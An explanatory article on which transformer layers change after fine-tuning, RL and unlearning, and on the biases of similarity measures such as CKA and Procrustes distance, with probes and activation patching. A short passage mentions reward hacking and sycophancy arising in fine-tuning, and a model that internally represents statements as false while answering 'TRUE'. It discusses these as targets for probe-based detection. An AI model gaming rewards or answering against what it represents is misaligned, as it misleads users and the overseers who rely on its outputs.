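# Which Layers of a Network Change After Pre-Training, and What Probing Them Shows About Transfer

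## What is a layer, and what does it mean for learning to transfer?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the errors the network makes on examples. Developers train most of today's networks more than once, first on broad data (pre-training) and then on something narrower, such as example answers to instructions, rewards for solved problems, or text from one profession. Further training means all training after pre-training.

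Further training starts from the weights that pre-training produced, so earlier learning affects later learning. This effect is called transfer, and much research tries to find where in the network it happens. Because networks are stacks of layers, researchers can compare each layer before and after further training, measuring how much it changed and what information they can extract from it. These measurements are fairly easy to make. Working out what they show about learning is harder, and depends on what a layer computes.

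### What a layer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The row of vectors then goes through the layers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six openly released models, gives typical dimensions. The smallest model has 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers, and the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

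Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes a set of proportions over the positions available to it (in a text-generating model, that position and the ones before it) and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.

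Neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its result to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is that vector after attention has added its output. Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, the vector at layer $\ell$ is the original embedding plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers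 unless one of them cancels it.

A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. A 32-layer model reading a 20-token prompt produces 640 of them, and which one a researcher picks matters a great deal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests several models on prompts like "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:". At the token "Seattle", no layer's hidden state can contain the information that the statement is false, because the model has not yet reached "France", but the hidden states at the final colon can.

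To produce an answer, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 250,000 rows in most of the K2-Horizon models). This gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, from which the model draws its next token. On the Seattle prompt, the relevant comparison is between the scores of "TRUE" and "FALSE".

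This design makes the phrase "layer 20 changed" ambiguous. It can mean that layer 20's weights changed or that its output hidden states did. Those hidden states include everything the layers below have added, so they can change a lot even when layer 20's own weights stay the same.

The coordinates of the residual stream also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks can therefore differ in every number in every hidden state and still be, for practical purposes, the same network.

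### Training stages and the checkpoints they leave

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text such as web pages, code and scientific papers. This is by far the largest phase. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for it in *Olmo 3*. The later phases differ from one another mainly in where the text comes from and what counts as an error.

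- Continued pre-training keeps next-token prediction and changes the data, towards mathematics, long documents or a specialist field. When it sits between pre-training and the later stages, developers often call it midtraining, though the term has no agreed definition. For Olmo 3 it took 100 billion tokens, plus another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
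- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version.
- In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers. Something else scores them, often a program that checks whether the answer is correct, and the update favours whatever scored well.

The order of post-training stages varies. The Olmo 3 "Think" models go through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The same team also applied RL directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO first, which lets researchers study the effect of RL separately from that of SFT. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five RL specialists from a single midtraining checkpoint, merged their weights into one model, and ran SFT last. A checkpoint taken after SFT may therefore have already gone through RL, depending on the model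 family.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and layer-by-layer comparison needs at least two of them. Developers do not always release both the base model and the finished one. Ettinger and colleagues note, for instance, that Qwen 3 32B was released without its base model. Even with both models, a researcher needs the checkpoints in between to tell which stage caused a given difference. Some developers now publish these. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 of them across its six models, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release with weights from every major stage, from pre-training to RL.

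The checkpoint with "base" in its name may not be the parent of the fine-tuned one. *Coopshift* (2026) documents two such cases among seven model families. It takes three checkpoints from each family: a base model, an SFT model and one with preference optimisation or RL on top. The developers of InternLM2 released two models that could be mistaken for the base, and one of them had extra pre-training that the SFT model never received. For SmolLM2, the SFT release lists a parent other than the published base model. A comparison with the wrong parent attributes some changes from pre-training to fine-tuning, or the reverse.

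### What can "transferred" mean?

To show that transfer happened, meaning that pre-training helped, a researcher needs a control. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compares four image classifiers: one with random weights, one that has been pre-trained, the pre-trained one after fine-tuning on the new task, and one trained on the new task from random weights. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the one trained from scratch shows whether pre-training improved final accuracy or sped up learning. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the pre-trained one shows what fine-tuning changed. Much layer-by-layer work makes only the second comparison, which cannot by itself show that pre-training helped.

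When pre-training helps, the most familiar explanation is that the network reused features it had already learned. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a structure in the hidden states, often a single direction, that corresponds to some concept and affects behaviour. For example, an image network that learned to detect edges in photographs may also detect them in X-rays.

But further training can also add new content. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a deliberately simple case, in which a small network must keep its useful features and learn one that it did not get from pre-training. Pre-training may well still help the network learn the new feature, if the old weights are a good starting point.

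A network may also represent exactly what it did before, while its later layers connect that content to different outputs. Barez and colleagues allow for this in their definition of model diffing, the search for internal differences between two models. These differences may be features that only one model has, or differences in how the two models use features they share.

These don't quite cover every possibility. Neyshabur and colleagues also distinguish feature reuse from low-level statistics of the data, such as the overall distribution of pixel values. A network could benefit from having adapted to those statistics without carrying over anything we would call knowledge.

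### Changed, decodable, used

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 32-layer base model to judge whether statements are true. The training data contains thousands of sentences about cities and countries, each followed by "This statement is:", and the model learns to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". A researcher then examines layer 20 at the final token position, before and after fine-tuning. The researcher can ask three questions about the layer at that position, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

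To test whether a layer changed, the researcher runs the same sentences through both checkpoints and compares the layer's hidden states, usually with a similarity score. The comparison doesn't take into account whether the sentences are true, so a large change might be related to the answer format or to every training sentence being about geography.

To test whether truth can be decoded from layer 20, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using only that layer's hidden states, then tests it on statements that were not in its training data. If the probe does well, the information is recoverable from the layer, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues warn that hidden states can contain unused leftovers from earlier processing.

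Testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching. In the version that Du and colleagues describe, the researcher runs the model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and saves the hidden states. A second run, on the matching false statement about Seattle, gives the model's normal answer. In a third run, the researcher uses the false statement again but replaces one hidden state with the saved one from the true statement. If $\log\,[P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE})]$ goes up, something in that hidden state affects the answer. This doesn't identify what, because the swap carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including the city. Swapping only the component along the probe's direction gives a more specific test.

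A claim that a model uses information must also specify the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criterion, which requires a system to use the information carried by an activation pattern to perform a particular task. The same truth signal may affect the output when the prompt asks whether a statement is true, but have no effect when the model is continuing a short story.

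A toy calculation shows that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use to choose its answer. Suppose the final hidden state has two coordinates, $(x, y)$, where $y$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $x$ is an unrelated quantity between $-1$ and $1$. Say the unembedding row for "TRUE" is $(2, 3)$ and the row for "FALSE" is $(-1, 3)$. The scores are then $2x + 3y$ and $-x + 3y$. Their difference is $3x$, and softmax depends only on differences, so truth has no influence on the choice between the two answers. Yet a probe that reads $y$ is right every time. Now suppose fine-tuning changes only the "FALSE" row, to $(-1, -3)$. The difference becomes $3x + 6y$, and since $6y$ always outweighs $3x$, the model answers correctly every time. Fine-tuning changed how the model uses the hidden state, but not the hidden state itself or what a probe could decode from it.

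The same thing can happen in the middle of the network, where the later layers take the place of the unembedding matrix. Here are four things that fine-tuning might have done to the statement-judging model, all of them invented, with the answers they would give at layer 20:

| What fine-tuning did | Hidden states changed? | Truth decodable? | Truth used for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered only layers 21–32, which now pick up a truth signal the base model ignored | No | Yes, before and after | Only after |
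| Rotated the hidden states and adjusted the later layers to match | Yes | Yes, but the old probe may fail and need retraining | Same as before |
| Added a constant "answer in one word" signal, while later layers decide by how famous the city is | Yes | Yes, before and after | No |
| Taught layer 25 to check the city against the country, which layer 20 carries separately | No | Not by a simple probe | No, though the city and the country are |

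The amount of change at layer 20 is not a reliable measure of how much the model has learned. In the first row, the model has learned a new skill without any change at layer 20, while in the second, every number at layer 20 is different even though the model has learned nothing.

### Removed, added or hidden

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from AI safety, where people want to know how training changed something dangerous or private that a model had learned. The clearest case is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge such as hazardous biology or someone's personal details. Afterwards the model no longer gives the answer, but it may have either lost the information or only stopped outputting it.

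*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the toy calculation above. Suppose the sensitive information lies along some direction in the final hidden state, and moving along that direction adds the same amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary. Softmax cancels the addition, so the information doesn't affect the output. The layers below determine how much information the hidden state holds, and the unembedding matrix determines how much of it reaches the output. Training can therefore reduce the amount that reaches the output to zero without changing the amount in the hidden state.

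*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it, which can act on the input, the hidden states or the output scores. Which kind a developer needs depends on who might attack. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ranks the possible outcomes from suppressed behaviour, through weakened representation, to true forgetting, and only true forgetting holds up against an attacker who has the weights and can inspect or retrain them. Suppression may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a chat window, though clever prompts sometimes get around it. It is weak protection for a model that anyone can download.

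Developers also worry about behaviours that fine-tuning adds. Barez and colleagues say that reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning, and they want to detect the internal changes behind them before a model is released. In the running example, suppose the developer fine-tunes the model to answer "TRUE" to a few convenient falsehoods. If the model still represents those statements as false and has only learned to answer otherwise, a probe on its hidden states could detect the mismatch. If training instead changed how the model represents the statements, the same probe would find no mismatch.

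## How is change in a layer measured, and when do the scores mislead?

The most direct way to measure how far further training moved a layer is to subtract its old weights from its new ones. If $W$ is one of the layer's weight matrices in the base model and $W'$ is the same matrix afterwards, the absolute change $\Delta_\ell$ and the relative change $\delta_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ are

$$\Delta_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_{W\in\ell}\|W'-W\|_F^2}\qquad\qquad \delta_\ell=\frac{\Delta_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_{W\in\ell}\|W\|_F^2}}$$

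The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The absolute change is larger for layers with more or larger weights, even if every weight moved by the same proportion, and the relative change corrects for that. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute change, summed over the four matrices of the attention block, so its measure excludes changes in the feed-forward block.

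Comparing a layer's weights before and after training isolates its own change from changes in the layers below. But a large change in weights can have no effect on the layer's output. For example, the attention block multiplies a vector by a "value" matrix and later by an "output" matrix, and training could rotate the first and apply the reverse rotation to the second without altering the result. A change also has no effect in practice if it lies in directions that no realistic input points in. Most comparisons therefore use hidden states.

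### Four scores for hidden states

The researcher runs $n$ inputs through both checkpoints and takes one hidden state per input at the chosen layer. Stacked as rows, these give a matrix $X$ for the base model and $Y$ for the further-trained one, each with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, where $p$ is the length of a hidden state (4,096 in many models with seven billion parameters). Two of the common scores compare the rows coordinate by coordinate:

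$$\text{cosine similarity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}\qquad\qquad \text{mean shift}=\|\bar y-\bar x\|$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if every hidden state keeps its direction, even if its length changes. Mean shift is the distance between the average hidden state before and after further training, so it misses changes that cancel out across inputs.

The other two scores compare how the hidden states sit relative to one another. Both start by centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. Procrustes distance then looks for the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$, and measures what is left:

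$$d^2=\min_R\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually rescale $X$ and $Y$ to norm 1 first, which puts $d^2$ between 0 (identical up to rotation) and 2.

Linear CKA never matches coordinates. For each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of every pair of inputs' hidden states, which gives two $n\times n$ tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. It then treats each table as one long vector and computes the cosine between them. The same number has a shorter form:

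$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

A small example shows how far these can disagree. Take four inputs whose hidden states in the base model are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Suppose further training turns all of them by 90 degrees, to $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Every new vector is at right angles to the old one, so the cosine similarity is 0, the value one would expect from two unrelated networks. For CKA,

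$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared norm of the last matrix is $64+4=68$, and the first two each have norm $\sqrt{68}$, so CKA is exactly 1. Other changes to the same four vectors produce other disagreements:

| Change to the four vectors | Cosine | Mean shift | CKA | Procrustes $d^2$ |
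|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turned by 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,10)$ added to each | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| All doubled in length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The invented model acquired a constant "answer in one word" signal, which added the same vector to every hidden state. Centring removes this vector completely, so CKA and Procrustes distance would show no change at that layer.

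Whether a score should ignore rotation depends on what the researcher is comparing. Nothing makes two networks trained separately from random weights use the same coordinates, so cosine similarity between their hidden states is not meaningful. A fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the base model, so a rotation between the two is a real change. Later layers would process the rotated hidden states incorrectly if they had not adjusted to the rotation.

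Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, with separately trained networks in mind. They objected to measures that ignore every invertible linear map, including the uneven stretching in the last row of the table, because once $p$ is at least $n$, such a map can turn almost any set of hidden states into any other, and all comparisons come out the same. They tested the alternatives on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, a good measure should rate the corresponding layer of another network as the most similar. CKA did so 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. No measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family that mostly disregards stretching, got above 15.1%. The gap was much smaller on transformers,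 where all the measures did reasonably well, but CKA still became the standard choice.

### Why unrelated layers can score 0.95

CKA can also mislead when there are few inputs. Suppose the entries of $X$ and $Y$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two layers have nothing in common. A diagonal entry of $K$ is the dot product of an input's hidden state with itself, a sum of $p$ squares, so it is about $p$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0, with a typical size of $\sqrt p$.

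In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $p\times p$ each, and the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, which leaves $np^2$. In the denominator nothing cancels, because every entry is squared. The diagonal of $K$ contributes $np^2$ to $\|K\|_F^2$ and the off-diagonal entries contribute about $n^2p$. The same holds for $L$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

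The similarity tables agree on the diagonal because every input resembles itself in every network, and this agreement raises the score even for pure noise. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which uses 238 textbook summaries in one comparison, flags this bias. With that many inputs and 4,096 dimensions, pure noise would score about 0.95. With 1,000 inputs, as in Zhao and colleagues' pooled analysis, it would score 0.80. Getting the noise score down to 0.1 would take almost 37,000 inputs.

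Real hidden states are less evenly spread than this. Most of their variance lies along a few directions, and the number that matters is an effective dimension called the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p$ are the variances along the principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance), it is

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

When all the variances are equal, $D=p$, and when one is much larger than the rest, $D$ is close to 1. Repeating the derivation with unequal variances gives a noise score of $D/(D+n)$. For $D=50$ and $n=238$ inputs, the score is 0.17, so 0.95 is close to a worst case.

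The bias also affects layers that have something in common. Let $\rho$ be the CKA with unlimited inputs. If the hidden states are roughly normally distributed and have the same variances in both checkpoints, the uncorrected score is about $(n\rho+D)/(n+D)$. For a layer that further training changed drastically, with $\rho=0.5$, the uncorrected score from 238 inputs would be 0.59 if $D=50$ and 0.97 if $D=4{,}096$. The effective dimension $D$ varies from layer to layer, so equal changes can produce unequal scores, and a depth profile (the amount of change plotted against layer depth) can slope for this reason alone.

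*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that uncorrected CKA can give high scores to unrelated data. The researchers first compared two random matrices, keeping one at 1,024 rows by 1,024 columns and widening the other from 10 columns to 250,000. By the approximation they quote, the score climbs from about 0.07 to 0.71. They then compared the layers of two image networks with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Uncorrected CKA rose from the lower layers to the upper ones. It also rose when they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures, and the shuffled scores were only slightly lower, so most of the pattern across layers was unrelated to what the people saw.

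The usual correction removes the diagonal. Set the diagonal entries of $K$ to zero, then replace ordinary centring with

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_{k}K_{ik}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_{k}K_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,m}K_{km}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad\text{for } i\neq j,\qquad \tilde K_{ii}=0$$

Do the same for $L$, and take the cosine of the two results:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

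This version can be slightly negative, and it stays near 0 for unrelated data, as it did for random matrices and shuffled scans in Murphy and colleagues' experiments. On the correctly matched scans, it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas of the brain resemble the lower layers of image networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same zero-diagonal trick to compute CKA in small batches, which makes it practical to use many inputs.

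Debiased CKA still isn't strictly unbiased, because the correction applies separately to the numerator and to each term under the square roots, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance, and proposes a related distance that has one. But the new distance doesn't rescale the two sets of hidden states, so it would count doubling every vector as a change. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) works out a further bias that arises when researchers record only some of a system's units. This bias is a serious problem for brain recordings but matters less for language models, where a researcher can read every coordinate.

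### High scores despite real change

More inputs won't fix the way CKA weights directions. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the pattern that the $i$-th component of $X$ traces across the inputs, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same for $Y$. CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and another 99 directions with variance 1, and further training removes all 99, along with about half of the total variance and anything those directions encoded. CKA between the old layer and the new one is still 0.995. Procrustes $d^2$, which depends on standard deviations rather than variances, is 0.58.

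Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a version of this on BERT, an early transformer with hidden states of 768 numbers. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until each measure showed a change larger than the typical distance between two BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds. Neither measure was very sensitive, but CKA was clearly worse. CKA distance (1 minus CKA) did not pass the threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe for whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold when about 85% of the components were gone and the probe was still at 70%.

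This matters for language models because a few coordinates of their residual streams often take values many times larger than all the others. These outlier dimensions also distort cosine similarity. If two hidden states both have a 50 in one coordinate, and 1,000 other coordinates of about size 1 that are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about $2500/3500$, or 0.71. Centring removes an outlier that is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect CKA. But a large coordinate that varies between inputs, such as one that is high only for prompts of a certain format, can still distort CKA.

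One remedy is to compare neighbourhoods instead of all pairs. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one such variant, CKNNA, which keeps only pairs of inputs that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks. The choice of measure can affect conclusions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that linear CKA and neighbourhood measures ranked models differently, with the small language model BLOOM-560M as its example. Another remedy is to rescale every coordinate to the same variance before comparing. That works, but the result then depends on which axes the network uses, so CKA is no longer invariant to rotation.

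CKA is also compressed near the top of its range. Being a cosine, it barely moves for small angles. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, proves that

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\|K-L\|_F}{\|K\|_F}$$

with $K$ and $L$ centred. One merged variant of Llama-2-7B differed from the original by $\varepsilon=0.056$, and its CKA was 0.9992. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar bound for small changes to the hidden states themselves. Converting scores to angles makes depth profiles easier to read. When Zhao and colleagues report that CKA falls from above 0.98 to about 0.94 at the top of their largest model, the gap from 1 triples, but the angle goes only from 11 degrees to 20. Angles help with sequences of checkpoints too. The angle between base and final model can't exceed the sum of the angles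 for the stages in between, whereas $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ comes with no such guarantee.

### Low scores despite unchanged behaviour

CKA can also collapse when hardly anything of consequence has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider what happens when some of the hidden states move together while the rest stay put. Let $S$ be the set that stays, $\rho_S$ its share of the inputs, and let all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered hidden states approaches

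$$\frac{\rho_S}{1-\rho_S}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio of the original hidden states. A later layer whose weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement would produce exactly the same output as before.

CKA can fall almost to 0 when a single input's hidden state moves far from all the others. Because CKA centres the data, the result is the same if all the others move together instead. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that starts at a typical length, CKA with the original approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves further away, although the other 9,999 hidden states keep exactly the same arrangement. Moving a whole group can lower CKA this way over a shorter distance. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and moved part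 of the data in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original quickly fell towards 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

The researchers then trained a network to produce CKA scores they chose. The training objective rewarded it for keeping its original outputs and for matching a target table of CKA values between its layers. The network started at 85.9% accuracy. A version trained to maximize CKA between all its layers reached 85.5%, and one trained to minimize it reached 85.4%. Other versions had CKA tables that looked like a Christmas tree or a goblin, also with almost no loss of accuracy. A plot of the last hidden layer of the maximum-similarity version showed that training had moved a group of points from one class far away from all the others. This is the kind of movement their theorem describes,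 though the objective did not specify it.

These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that ordinary training may not produce them. But fine-tuning could plausibly move one group of inputs away from the rest, as might happen when a model learns to refuse certain requests. A low CKA would then reflect a real change, though the score would depend mainly on how far the group moved and how many such prompts the researcher included.

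Noise lowers the score too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a network that has the same content as another plus strong random activity in directions that don't matter. If the shared content occupies $k$ dimensions, uncorrected CKA on $n$ inputs falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that even without noise, two networks computing the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to 0 simply because they duplicate different features. For example, if both networks carry two unrelated features of equal variance, but one stores 100 copies of the first and the other stores 100 copies of the second, their CKA is 0.02.

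### Do the scores follow function?

Ding and colleagues also tested the measures statistically. They collected sets of networks or layers, took the best performer on some task as the reference, and measured how far each of the others was from it in hidden states and in accuracy. A useful measure of hidden-state distance should rank them in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps do. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the components that matter most in the layer.

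| What differed | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth and pre-training seed | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer depth and pre-training seed | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model: misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
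| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Model: antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Model: numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance is always close to the best measure, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. For studying further training, the drop in agreement from the upper half of the table to the lower half matters more. The first three rows compare the scores with what a probe can decode from a layer. The last three compare them with how the whole model behaves on unusual test questions, where agreement ranges from moderate to almost none. The two halves differ in other ways too, since a first layer and a twelfth layer are much further apart than two fine-tuning runs, and large differences are easier to rank. But models that differ only in their fine-tuning are much closer to the case of further training, and no measure reached 0.6 on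 them.

Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally, one trained on random labels (so that it could only memorise) and one with no training. CKA between their early layers was high, even though the filters looked nothing alike and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

### Which tokens, which inputs

All of these scores need one hidden state per input, but a text has one for every token. Zhao and colleagues average over all of a text's tokens for their CKA scores. The average is stable, but it can hide changes that are confined to a few positions. If further training alters only the final token of a 256-token prompt, the average moves by 1/256 of the alteration. In the statement-judging example, the model's answer comes from the final token, a colon. A score that uses only the last token detects a change in how the model processes the middle of the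 text only if attention has carried that change to the end.

A researcher could also treat every token as a separate input, but the number of texts would still be a better measure of sample size than the number of tokens. A hundred texts of 256 tokens would give 25,600 rows, yet the small-sample bias may remain because tokens from one text resemble one another in any network. The debiased formula doesn't correct for this, since it removes only the diagonal, where each token is compared with itself. Leaving out all pairs from the same text would be safer.

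The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of tokens. If half of the inputs are computer code and half are English prose, both checkpoints will separate the two, probably along their direction of greatest variance. CKA will then be high almost regardless of how further training changed the model's handling of either. With prose alone, the same pair of checkpoints could score much lower. No choice of inputs is neutral, because fine-tuning data, ordinary web text, and ordinary text wrapped in the chat format that only the fine-tuned model has seen each measure a different change.

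The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed similarities between image models on samples of different sizes. Most versions of CKA, including the linear one, stabilised at about 10,000 images. A version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the sample. So the neighbourhood measures that help with outlier dimensions need more data.

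### What a sound comparison reports

The necessary information includes the estimator, the number of inputs and dimensions, the token positions, and the source of the inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) is a good example. It states that it uses the debiased estimator on 25,000 inputs with 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, and that shuffling the pairs lowers the score to 0.0005 or less.

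That shuffle is worth doing with any measure. The researcher permutes the rows of $Y$, so that each input's hidden state in one checkpoint sits opposite a different input's hidden state in the other, and computes the score again. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) repeats this 1,000 times and reports the mean and spread of the shuffled scores along with

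$$p\text{-value}=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}$$

According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), correcting CKA by its shuffled scores gives nearly the same values as the debiasing formula, and the method also works for measures that have no such formula. However, a test for any similarity between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant will almost always give a significant result, because the two share most of their computation.

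The more informative baseline is another training run. If fine-tuning twice with different random seeds gives two models whose layer 20 differs as much as each differs from the base model, then much of the change at layer 20 may be incidental. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares models after unlearning with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. For ResNet-56, an image network, the retrained models had low CKA with one another, and one unlearning method scored as close to the chosen retrained model as other retrained models did, or slightly closer. The method would have looked successful if the study had compared it with only one retrained model.

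A baseline can also correct comparisons of how much each layer changes. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, trained a small image network from random weights and found that its early layers still changed less than its later ones. Little change in the early layers during fine-tuning is therefore not, by itself, evidence that pre-training left something worth keeping there. They also fine-tuned a pre-trained network on images with random labels, which offer no general rule to learn, and its hidden states changed more than with the correct labels.

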